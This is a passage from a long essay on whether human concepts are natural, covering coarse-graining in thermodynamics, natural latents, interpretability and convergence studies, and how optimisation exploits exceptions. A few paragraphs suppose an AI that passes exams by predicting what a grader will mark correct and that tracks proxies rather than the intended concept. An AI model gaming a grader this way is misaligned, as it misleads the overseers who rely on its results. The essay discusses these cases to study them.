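The theorem depends on several assumptions, and each limits how much it can do for human concepts.

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions. A machine with a finer model would presumably predict some things better than people do, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for those things. The machine and people might still agree about others, such as thermometer readings, and the theorem can apply there.

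They also have to divide the world into the same parts, because the choice of parts can determine what counts as natural. In Chakraborty's version of Ehrenfest's model, suppose the two parts are the first and second halves of a numbered list of the particles. Whether the total number in the left chamber is odd or even is not a natural latent, because nobody can work it out from half the particles. Now suppose the parts are the state of the whole gas today and its state a million steps later. The number switches between odd and even at every step, so either state is enough to work out which it is today. After so many steps the two states have practically nothing else in common, so this variable is now a natural latent, even though it is useless.

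Finally, a natural latent has to exist, and often none does. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be calculated from either part, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. The heights of two siblings fail this test. They have a correlation of about 0.5, and the shared genes and upbringing that explain it can't be calculated from either sibling's height. Here Alice and Bob could explain the correlation with different variables, neither of which determines the other.

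Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

### Does the choice of macrostates belong to the observer?

The results on closure and natural latents suggest that the world determines which coarse descriptions are good. A sceptic can reply that even in thermodynamics, the best case for this view, physicists make choices that don't follow from the laws of physics.

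The first is the choice of macrostates. The laws of motion determine how each microstate changes, but not how to group microstates. Physicists group them when they decide to track volume and energy.

Entropy then depends on that choice, since Boltzmann's formula counts the microstates in a macrostate. Suppose a wall separates half a mole of neon-20 from half a mole of neon-22 at the same temperature and pressure. When the wall is removed and the gases mix, the entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin for someone who distinguishes the two isotopes, but doesn't change for someone who treats neon as one gas. Chemists in 1900 treated it as one gas because nobody yet knew that neon had isotopes, and their figure of zero never led them to a wrong forecast. An engineer with a membrane that lets only one isotope through could get up to 1,700 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature.

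Physicists also choose cutoffs. In the row of magnets, they can sum over every second magnet or replace each group of three with its majority direction, and they can stop after any number of rounds. The couplings at each stage depend on these choices.

On this view, temperature and entropy are natural only for creatures with certain instruments and interests, and a machine with different ones might describe the same gas in other terms. (Agreement among today's neural networks would not settle the matter, since people chose the data that most of them learn from.)

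The objection is right that the observer chooses a grouping, but that choice doesn't determine whether the grouping works. An observer can group the Ehrenfest particles by "mostly on the left", but the resulting description doesn't contain enough information to predict its own future states. With two-cell blocks, Israeli and Goldenfeld had 14 non-trivial ways to colour the blocks black or white, and for about two-thirds of the elementary rules none of the 14 worked. Cutoffs are similar. Different averaging schemes give different intermediate couplings, but any scheme carried out correctly gives the same critical exponents, which experimenters measure.

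Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly subjective, because the system determines which descriptions are valid but the observer picks among them. In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they mention that a single block size often allowed several valid descriptions, which captured different aspects of the same automaton. Liu and Zhang similarly conclude that whether a coarse description counts as an improvement depends on which coarse-graining an observer uses and which property they want to improve, but that the answer is determined once these are fixed. Using a shared standard to choose the best coarse-graining reduces the dependence on the observer but doesn't remove it, because the standard is itself a choice and several coarse-grainings may tie for best.

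This seems right for exact closure, but most everyday concepts could be closed only approximately, which leaves more to the observer. Liu and Zhang measure approximate closure by comparing two procedures: letting the system run and then coarse-graining it, or coarse-graining it first and then applying the coarse rules. The largest mismatch between the results is the closure defect, and the observer has to decide how large a defect is acceptable. A forester who wants to know how much timber an oak wood will yield in ten years can treat all healthy oaks of the same age and size alike. A plant pathologist who wants to know which trees will survive a new fungus can't treat them alike if they differ in their resistance.

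The neon example suggests that the choice between the remaining descriptions usually depends on which distinctions people's instruments respond to. Neon can be soundly described as one gas or as two, and each description supports accurate forecasts about the experiments it covers. The distinction between the isotopes started to matter when people built instruments that responded to it.

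## Would a model that predicts from finer detail still use human-scale concepts?

A coarse description can be sound even if no one needs it. A machine that tracked every atom could predict the result of every experiment on neon without grouping the atoms into one gas or two. But the argument from physics owes much of its appeal to the idea that such a machine would arrive at our groupings anyway, because they hold most of the information useful for prediction. Philosophers have tested this idea on imaginary predictors, and researchers can now look for human concepts inside trained neural networks.

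### Dennett's Martians

In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who are superb physicists and see a stock exchange as a crowd of subatomic particles. They can calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports closing prices, without knowing that brokers or bids exist.

Dennett thinks these Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they can predict every movement of a broker's finger and vocal cords as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern, and Dennett argues that people can describe it only by attributing beliefs and desires to the broker.

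He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and an Earthling. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction miles away and avoid a collision. The Earthling's success with so little information looks like magic to the Martian.

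Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett defined data as containing a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is a grid of 900 dots printed in black and white stripes, with some dots wrong at random. A full list takes 900 bits, but someone who has spotted the stripes can send the rule for them plus a list of corrections. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the corrections need about 73 bits. At 10% they need about 420, at 25% about 730, and at 50% the rule saves nothing. Explanations in terms of belief and desire also have a high error rate, but they save so much description that Dennett counts the pattern as real.

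An obvious reply is that the Martians can predict just as much without our concepts. Dennett's point concerns what would have happened if the broker's finger had moved differently, but a Martian who can calculate what will happen can calculate that too. After enough trials, the Martians could list all the movements that have the same effect on the market, and they would then have the concept of ordering 500 shares, even if they had no name for it. Dennett shows that the pattern exists, but not that a predictor with unlimited resources would have any use for it.

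But to predict an event an hour ahead with certainty from particles alone, the Martian would need to know about everything within one light-hour, because a signal from anywhere in that region could arrive in time to change the outcome. That region is a sphere with a radius of 1.1 billion kilometres, greater than Jupiter's distance from the Sun. The Earthling needed to hear only one side of a telephone call to make his prediction. If the Martian's knowledge of the particles were even slightly imprecise, he would learn things from the call that were missing from his own data.

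### An AI that models the world as quantum fields

A similar predictor appears in the discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). In the post, Wentworth guesses that he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter most. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right.

In the comments, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes people, since it simulates them, but no step in its reasoning uses the concept of a person. Giving this AI a human goal in the form its model uses would require specifying the goal in terms of quantum fields.

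The commenter ozziegooen objected that graduate physicists can answer a mechanics question without bringing in relativity, so a far more capable AI should be able to use human terms when asked. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered that the AI would have no reason to do this. It could simulate the effects of each sound its loudspeaker might make and play whichever one achieved its goal. In an exam, it could predict what a grader would physically mark as correct without working out what the question meant.

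An AI that predicts from finer detail could still translate its model into human-scale concepts. To find out whether something is a tree, it could simulate a competent English speaker looking at it and predict whether the speaker would call it a tree. This would be slow and would reproduce the speaker's mistakes, but it would work for any concept that people can apply when asked.

Another commenter doubted that there is a single correct translation to find. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at 20 °C, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three descriptions. To a superintelligence, people might be like the thermostat. A reply in the thread points out that, unlike thermostats, people have goals that some imaginary situations would clearly satisfy and others clearly would not. This seems right, though people themselves are unsure about many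 other situations.

One objection is that an AI trained to match a philosopher's verdicts could succeed without modelling the philosopher's beliefs. A commenter who defended the thought experiment pointed out that it could instead forecast the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the state of the transistors that store the philosopher's works. All three methods give the same answers during training. Once the philosopher leaves the room, the AI can still forecast the sound waves there perfectly, but the forecasts no longer have anything to do with philosophy.

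Their opponent in the thread made two good points. The AI would have practised reading words off simulated people constantly in training, so it should do it well. Engineers also keep back some data for testing, and a model that failed on new data would lose its makers money, giving them a strong incentive to fix it. The defender answered that test data normally come from the same sources as training data, so they contain the same accidental correlations. And if nobody asks the philosopher about a case, there is no verdict to compare with the AI's answer.

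The tests would probably catch errors in cases that somebody eventually checks. For unchecked cases, the problem resembles FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones, where good results on familiar data didn't show what the network would do elsewhere. Human concepts could still be definable in terms of quantum fields, and a good enough simulation could show what the philosopher would have said if asked. But accurate predictions in training don't determine which of several variables the AI has learned to track.

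### Limited computing power and lower error

No such AI could exist. The same commenter admitted this and called it a worst case for the sake of argument. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Simulations in chemistry usually advance about a femtosecond per step, so simulating an hour takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps. At one operation per atom per step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 50 billion times the age of the universe to simulate one person for an hour. This estimate leaves out quantum mechanics and everything the person interacts with.

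Any real machine therefore has to discard almost all of the detail, as people do, but it need not keep the same details. A machine with a million times a person's memory could use variables that are far too detailed for any human to use but still far coarser than a full physical description.

Another commenter similarly argued that a powerful AI would want much smaller errors than the human model of the world makes, and that perhaps every model that achieves this is very different from ours. Such an AI could still understand people, much as adults understand a four-year-old who thinks that some people are Good and others Evil, and that the government would stop doing Bad things if Good people replaced the Evil ones. Adults can predict what the child will say next, but they wouldn't use the child's theory to predict what a government will do.

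The example shows that a machine could retain a human concept either by using it to forecast the world or by representing it as part of what people think. A machine that forecasts people well will almost certainly need to represent their concepts, since people act on them even when they are confused. Step 4 of the argument from physics is the stronger claim that the concepts themselves will go on supporting accurate forecasts.

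Lower error requires different concepts only in some cases. Finer detail can't improve on predictions made from exact knowledge of a closed set of variables, but it will improve forecasts that use a roughly closed concept such as "healthy". The theorem on natural latents doesn't apply to those forecasts, because the two agents' predictions would differ.

### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

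Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

Researchers simulated planets in many solar systems and recorded each orbit as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was trained on 20 billion tokens, where each token is one coordinate of a position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

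Vafa and colleagues next trained the model further to predict the force on the planet, using a small set of examples. If the model had already organised what it learned around Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were poor. The team then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law these forces implied. The formula it found did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

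Their general method is to give a network many small invented tasks whose right answers depend only on the state of a proposed model of the world. They then check whether the network gives similar answers for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states. For the board game Othello, the state should be the position of the pieces, but the networks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. This coarse-graining suits the training task of predicting the next move. It is not closed, because two positions with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

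Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the failure with orbits depended heavily on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and represented every bin by an arbitrary list of numbers, so the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. After training, it had only partly recovered the order. The best simple read-out of a planet's coordinate accounted for about 86% of the variation, and nearby positions were so scrambled that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network has little chance of finding an inverse-square law without accurate distances.

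Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's force.

The effect of the third change makes sense mathematically. Over a short interval Δ*t*,

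next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δ*t*²

A network that has only the last two positions must work out the acceleration, which Newton's law gives, whereas a network with a long record of positions can fit an ellipse and extend it.

For a single planet and a sun of known mass, the two descriptions contain the same information. Kepler's needs four numbers to fix a flat ellipse and the planet's place on it, and Newton's needs four for the planet's position and velocity. Either set can be calculated from the other. For example, the ellipse's semi-major axis *a* follows from the planet's distance *r* and speed *v*:

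1/*a* = 2/*r* − *v*²/*GM*

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. The acceleration is therefore available from Kepler's description even if a network never uses it.

The difference would matter if something disturbed the planet. If a sudden push made a planet in a circular orbit move 20% faster, its year would become about 2.4 times as long. Two positions after the push would be enough to calculate the new orbit, but a network that fitted one ellipse to positions from before and after the push would get that orbit wrong.

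So a network can make excellent predictions without using a human concept, even when that concept is exactly right. The description a network used also depended on how much of the past it had as input, even though the planets were the same. But these networks had one narrow task, and a network that also had to predict comets, tides and cannonballs would gain much more from the concept of force.

As with the orbits, accurate prediction alone did not determine which variables the networks used in an earlier experiment. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues trained networks on videos of moving objects and then estimated how many variables the networks needed. For a double pendulum, which physicists describe with two angles and two angular velocities, the estimate was about 4.7. Two of the network's variables roughly matched the angles, but the team couldn't interpret the others. This is unsurprising,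 because any reversible mixture of four good variables also describes the system completely. In later work Chen and others required the variables to change smoothly over time, which made them easier to use in equations of motion.

### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their tests used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others whose representations in a vision network were most similar to its own. Then they did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with the vision networks.

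The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. By chance, about 0.1 of the ten would match. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or a large remaining difference. The test is also fairly coarse. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be pictures of other animals, so two networks can agree without dividing up dogs in the same way.

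Part of the apparent trend came from the measurements. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that some standard similarity scores rise as networks get larger, even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling which items were paired across the networks. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure then disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent the same items as similar but may differ in how they arrange the items overall.

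There is better evidence for translation between language models. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a system that converts one model's numerical representations of texts into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The converted versions were often very close to the second model's own representations. You would expect this if the models had learned similar relations between texts, although all of them had learned from human writing.

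### Do better predictors become less human?

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that patterns people can't see in photographs can carry real information about what is in them. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network put them in the wrong category. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong category, so that all the dogs might be labelled "frog", and trained a new network on the result. Although every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, the new network classified ordinary photographs from ten categories correctly 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

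In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. Features visible to people transferred better. At least some of the patterns people can't see seem to be shortcuts that suit one kind of training task, whereas visible features help with many.

A 2022 study by Thomas Fel and colleagues tested more directly whether accuracy conflicts with being human-like. It compared 84 image-recognition networks with records of which parts of a picture people rely on. The most accurate networks matched people less well than some less accurate ones did. But when the team trained networks to use the same parts of pictures as people do, the networks became both more accurate and more human-like. So the trade-off came from the earlier training methods, and greater accuracy did not require using different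 parts of a picture than people do.

However, in 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of very different designs tended to make the same mistakes on distorted pictures, while people made different ones. This gap narrowed when the networks' training sets were 10 to 1,000 times larger.

In reading, larger language models really have become worse models of people. People spend longer on words that they don't expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

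surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger models predict text better, but their surprisal predicts less accurately how long people spend reading each word. In a companion study, surprisal matched reading times best after about two billion words or word fragments of training, and the match then worsened. Larger models are especially good at predicting rare words such as names. If a small model gives a surname a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a large one gives it 1 in 30, the surprisal falls from about 10 bits to 5, but an ordinary reader still slows down.

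This fits the comment that much lower error makes a model less human, but it is weak evidence that the model uses different concepts. Someone who had read a thousand times as much as anyone else would also be less surprised by the surname, but would presumably still have the concept of a surname.

### Can people read a network's concepts?

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have extracted millions of "features" from language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Many look like familiar human concepts. A commenter under Wentworth's post mentioned a Golden Gate Bridge feature that is related to features for Alcatraz, San Francisco and other bridges, and thought such results were fairly conclusive evidence for natural abstractions.

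The first author of OpenAI's study of GPT-4 replied that people overrated how well anyone could explain these features. A feature should be active whenever its explanation applies, and only then. One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but most uses of the word didn't activate it, and it turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Researchers also tend to look at the examples that activate a feature most strongly, which often fit a simple explanation much better than the rest.

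The extracted features also left out a great deal. When 16 million features replaced the activity in one part of GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

### Do models share our concepts because they share our data?

Most of the agreement between networks and people can be explained by the networks' training data, without appealing to physics. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the commenter who cited the Golden Gate Bridge feature described them as distilled from humans. A model that has to predict sentences about bridges needs the concept of a bridge, whether or not that concept is natural for every mind. Image data has the same problem, because people choose what to photograph and which pictures to keep.

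Some evidence favours this explanation. In 2022 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared which of three pictures people and networks picked as the odd one out. A network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and training task had a large effect. The networks represented food and animals well, but did much worse on concepts such as royalty. If prediction alone led every capable network to the same concepts, the training data should matter less than it did.

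The orbit experiments also fit the explanation. Those networks learned from simulated positions with no human descriptions, and the original one did not learn the concept of force. But Liu and colleagues got a network to represent force without showing it any human text, so a network can learn at least one human concept without human data.

Chess is a better test, because AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind looked for human chess concepts in its internal activity. They could calculate many of them from that activity with simple formulas, including the balance of material between the players and threats to the king. People invented the rules of chess but didn't give AlphaZero these concepts, so it must have found them because they help to predict who will win.

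Vafa and colleagues point out that being able to read a concept out of a network's internal activity does not establish that the network uses it, because many different descriptions may be recoverable from the same activity. The chess result therefore shows that these concepts are available inside AlphaZero, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaZero's moves depend on them.

AlphaZero also had useful concepts that are rare or absent in human play. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted some of them and chose chess positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

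Human data therefore seem to explain much of the agreement between people and language models, but not all of it. Networks can find a human concept without human data when it helps with the task, as AlphaZero found the balance of material in chess. For concepts that matter mainly because people care about them, such as royalty, there is much less evidence that a network would find them without learning from people or having to predict what people do.

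## What happens to coarse concepts when an agent can act on the fine detail?

An agent that acts on its model can change the system it is modelling, unlike a network that only forecasts orbits. Coarse concepts therefore have to meet a stricter requirement when an agent uses them to act. A coarse description can predict a system's coarse behaviour well while nobody manipulates the detail it leaves out, then fail as soon as someone does.

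Suppose Ehrenfest's two connected chambers hold 50 red and 50 blue particles, with 50 particles in each chamber. All the particles follow the same rules, so the number on the left is closed and will stay near 50. Someone then fits the opening with a filter that only red particles can pass through. If the 50 on the left were all red, about half of them will leave and nothing will replace them, so the number falls to about 25. If they were all blue, it rises to about 75, and if the colours were evenly mixed, it stays near 50. The initial count and the action were the same in all three cases, so knowing both would not be enough to forecast the result.

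The closure described earlier is observational, because it concerns a system that runs by itself. *Interventional* closure also requires the coarse description to predict how the system responds to every action an agent can take, as accurately as the microscopic description would. Whether it does depends on which actions are available. Widening the opening affects both colours alike, so the count still predicts what follows. The filter breaks the symmetry between particles that made the count closed, so the count is no longer enough to predict what follows.

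The philosopher David Wallace argues in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014) that thermodynamics has always been about interventions. Electrodynamics describes how charges and fields evolve if left alone, but the thermodynamic state of a gas in equilibrium stays the same until someone squeezes it, stirs it or removes a partition. The laws of thermodynamics concern what people can bring about by doing these things.

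### Two kinds of argon

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagines that argon is, unknown to us, a mixture of two gases, A1 and A2. They differ only in that A2 dissolves in "whifnium", an element nobody has discovered. Half a mole of A1 fills one half of a container, and half a mole of A2 fills the other. Someone removes the partition, and the gases mix. Today's physicists would say the entropy has not changed, and every measurement they could make would be consistent with that. Chemists in 1900 would have said the same about mixing the isotopes of neon.

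After the discovery of whifnium, physicists would assign the same event, down to the path of each atom, an entropy increase of

Δ*S* = −*nR* [*f* ln *f* + (1 − *f*) ln (1 − *f*)]

where *n* is the total number of moles, *f* is the fraction that is A1, and *R* is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. For half a mole of each gas this is *R* ln 2, the same 5.8 joules per kelvin as for the two isotopes of neon.

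The new figure has practical consequences. Suppose the container sits in a heat bath at 300 kelvin, and someone puts a whifnium piston beside the partition before removing it. A2 passes through the piston, so its pressure becomes equal on both sides. A1 can't, so it pushes the piston as it expands into the whole container, and does 864 joules of work with heat from the bath. A second piston, which only A1 can cross, gets the same amount of work from A2. The total is *T* Δ*S*, or about 1.7 kilojoules, the same as for neon.

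A physicist who had never heard of whifnium would think the second law had failed. As far as they could tell, the argon ended in the state it started in, yet 1.7 kilojoules of heat had turned entirely into work. The better-informed physicist could make the same mistake, since A2 might itself be two gases that a third person can separate. Jaynes therefore restates the second law as a claim about what people can reproducibly achieve by manipulating the variables they have chosen. He thinks this should increase confidence in the law, because an apparent violation gives experimenters a reason to look for a variable they have missed.

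As with neon, the one-gas description stays accurate for anyone who doesn't use the new materials, but nobody could have stated that condition before the discovery.

### Is entropy relative to what people can do?

The formula for Δ*S* doesn't depend on how different the two gases are. If we imagine increasingly similar gases, the entropy of mixing stays at 5.8 joules per kelvin until the gases are identical, when it drops to zero. The paradox in Jaynes's title is this jump, which J. Willard Gibbs discussed in the 1870s.

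*The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ* (Myrvold 2020), whose title uses Maxwell's shorthand for "thermodynamics", explains the jump by defining entropy relative to a list of possible manipulations. For each way the list allows of getting from one state to another, we divide the heat absorbed from each source by that source's temperature and add up the results. The entropy difference between the two states is the upper limit of these totals. More similar gases take longer to separate, but the definition puts no limit on time, so the entropy difference stays the same until separation becomes impossible.

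On this definition, two gases of different colours have no entropy of mixing if nobody can push one without pushing the other. Differences between the particles themselves don't guarantee an entropy of mixing either. The blobs in a tin of paint may all contain different numbers of atoms, but sliding a partition into the tin doesn't lower the entropy of the paint.

Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats a coarse-graining as a measure of how finely an agent can control a system. Suppose a mole of gas is momentarily all in the left half of a box. Someone who can only work with the gas after it has settled gains nothing from learning this. Someone who can insert a partition before the gas spreads can then let it expand slowly and get 1.7 kilojoules of work at 300 kelvin. The two agents assign the gas different entropies, and Wallace says neither is uniquely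 correct. On his account, information about a system is useful only when it concerns something the agent can control, so a machine that knew where every molecule was but had only an ordinary engineer's control over the gas would get no more work out of it than the engineer.

Other writers think this makes physics depend too much on people. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, quote David Albert asking why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) rejects the idea that entropy measures an observer's knowledge and defends Boltzmann's version. *Quantum statistical mechanics from a Bohmian perspective* (2023) reports one reason to prefer that version, which is that it depends on the molecules' actual trajectory, whereas the Gibbs entropy depends on a probability distribution that someone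 assigns. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* also maintains that irreversible events are objective. It attributes the confusion to two uses of the word "knowledge", but accepts that someone might come to control more variables.

Albert is right that milk dissolves regardless of what anyone knows. But Boltzmann's entropy depends on the choice of macrostates, as the neon example showed, so it is still relative. Robertson and Prunkl's better answer is that a relative quantity can still be objective. In special relativity, the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees what it is in a given frame. Everyone can likewise agree that the entropy of mixing the two argons is zero relative to one list of operations and 5.8 joules per kelvin relative to another. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, also argue that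 "subjective or objective" is too crude a choice.

For the argument from physics, this means that a concept's record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence about what would happen if someone acquired new means of acting, because people built up the record with the means they had at the time.

### Maxwell's demon and its memory

In 1867 Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two gases at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one side heats up and the other cools without any work being done. Myrvold thinks most of the later literature missed Maxwell's purpose, which was to show that the conclusions of thermodynamics apply to people who handle molecules in bulk and might not apply to someone who could handle them individually.

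Leo Szilard reduced the demon to an engine with one molecule in a box, in a 1929 paper.

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Find out which side the molecule is on.
3. Let the molecule push the partition towards the empty side, drawing heat from the surroundings, until it has the whole box again.

The average pressure of one molecule is *kT*/*V*, so as its volume doubles it does work

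*W* = *kT* ln 2

This is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin for one bit of information, so a joule would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ cycles. The same figure accounts for the argon, since one bit per molecule, recording whether it is A1 or A2, gives 1.7 kilojoules per mole.

At the end of step 3 the box is back to its original state, but the demon still has a record of where the molecule was. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) points out that the cycle is complete only when the memory is blank again. The laws of motion are reversible, so they never turn two different states into one. At the start there were two possibilities for the molecule and one for the memory. If the molecule ends in the same condition whichever side it was on, the memory must now have two possibilities. Blanking the memory passes them on to the surroundings, which releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This minimum heat for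 erasing a bit is Landauer's bound, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It equals the most work that Szilard's engine can extract.

Robertson and Prunkl report that some physicists treat Landauer's principle as beyond question while some philosophers reject it, notably John Norton, who has criticised several of its proofs. Wallace accepts the standard view of the demon's memory but thinks information has little to do with it. He compares a blank memory to a body at absolute zero. An ordinary heat engine running between that body and the warm gas could extract as much work as the demon without measuring anything, until the body warmed up.

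Experimenters have built devices on this scale. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues watched a pair of joined plastic beads, each about 0.3 micrometres across, as molecules of liquid jostled it on an electrical "staircase". Whenever the beads happened to move up a step, the team changed the voltages to stop them falling back. The beads climbed, converting information into stored energy with 28% efficiency. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured the work needed to erase one bit, stored as a bead's position to the left or right of centre. Slower erasure took less work, which levelled off at 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, close to Landauer's bound of 0.69 *kT*. In both experiments the cameras, computers and other equipment used vastly more energy than the beads gained or lost.

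Wallace separates two claims that people call the second law. The first, that entropy never falls, holds only relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. The second, due to Kelvin, is that no machine can keep running on heat drawn from a single source. It survives once the memory of Maxwell's demon is included, and Wallace derives it even for an agent with complete control of every particle. If that agent knows only a gas's temperature, the gas could be in any of an enormous number of microstates, and no reversible operation can reduce that number. Robertson and Prunkl add that people can now manipulate single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of an engine has not changed.

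### Spin echo and the recovery of lost order

In 1950 Erwin Hahn reported an experiment in which order that seemed lost returned. The protons in water behave like tiny magnets. A radio pulse can line them up so that they rotate together in a magnetic field and produce a measurable signal. In a field of one tesla they turn 42.6 million times a second. But if the field varies by one part in a million across the sample, some turn about 43 more times a second than others. Within a few hundredths of a second they point in all directions and the signal vanishes.

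A second pulse can flip every proton so that those that were ahead are now behind by the same amount. They are like runners of different speeds who all turn around at a whistle and reach the starting line together. If the second pulse comes 0.1 seconds after the first, the signal returns at 0.2 seconds. In pure water, the returning signal would have about 90% of its original strength, because random interactions between molecules take a few seconds to destroy the order.

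A sample whose protons actually point in random directions also gives no signal. Someone who only watched would correctly predict that the signal from both samples will stay at zero. But the second pulse produces an echo in the first sample and none in the random one. So the macrostate "no signal" works well for predicting what the samples do when left alone, but not how they respond to a radio pulse.

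In 1971, Won-Kyu Rhim, Alexander Pines and John Waugh recovered order even from spins that strongly influenced one another. They called their procedure a Loschmidt demon, after the physicist who had objected that reversed molecules would retrace their paths. Chakraborty writes that entropy can fall spontaneously only if someone has inverted the momenta in the starting state with "conspiratorial precision". In the spin experiments, pulses applied to the whole sample come close to this without anyone measuring a single proton, just as someone can use a whifnium piston without finding out which argon atoms are A2. An agent can therefore act on fine detail without a complete microscopic model, as long as it has an operation that the detail responds to.

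### How optimisation finds the exceptions

Most coarse regularities have exceptions, which people can ignore because they are rare. But an optimiser, meaning any process that searches many possible states for one that scores highly on some measure, can find exceptions that would seldom arise by chance.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with a mild version of the problem. People with strong grips tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms. Alexander applies this to concepts such as happiness. Life satisfaction and cheerful feelings usually go together, so the word "happiness" can cover both, but in surveys Nordic countries tend to rank highest for life satisfaction and Latin American countries for cheerful feelings. Moral theories also mostly agree about everyday cases, but they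 diverge when someone imagines a world that satisfies one of them as fully as possible.

The statistical effect alone does only modest harm. Suppose an indicator and its target both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. Out of a million states, the one that scores highest on the indicator will, on average, be 4.4 standard deviations above the mean on the target, compared with about 4.9 for the best state available.

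Rare, large errors do far more damage, because they can make a more powerful search produce a worse outcome. Suppose the indicator is exactly right except in one state in 10,000, where a fault makes it read 10 standard deviations above the mean whatever the target is. Its overall correlation with the target is then 0.995. Someone who picks the highest reading from 100 states has a 1% chance of meeting a fault and will usually get a target value about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who picks from a million states will almost certainly choose a faulty one, whose expected target value is just the mean.

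Computer memory is a physical example. It stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and programmers write software as if only the bits mattered. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits it never accessed. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, after as few as 139,000 reads. Ordinary programs very rarely do this, so the description in terms of bits had almost always been accurate. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to give a program with few permissions control of a computer.

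A search can exploit fine detail without an adversary directing it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The resulting circuit worked, but its performance dropped when he fixed the values of some cells that had no connection to the output. The circuit relied on physical effects that an engineer's logic diagram leaves out, which his method allowed because it rewarded only correct answers.

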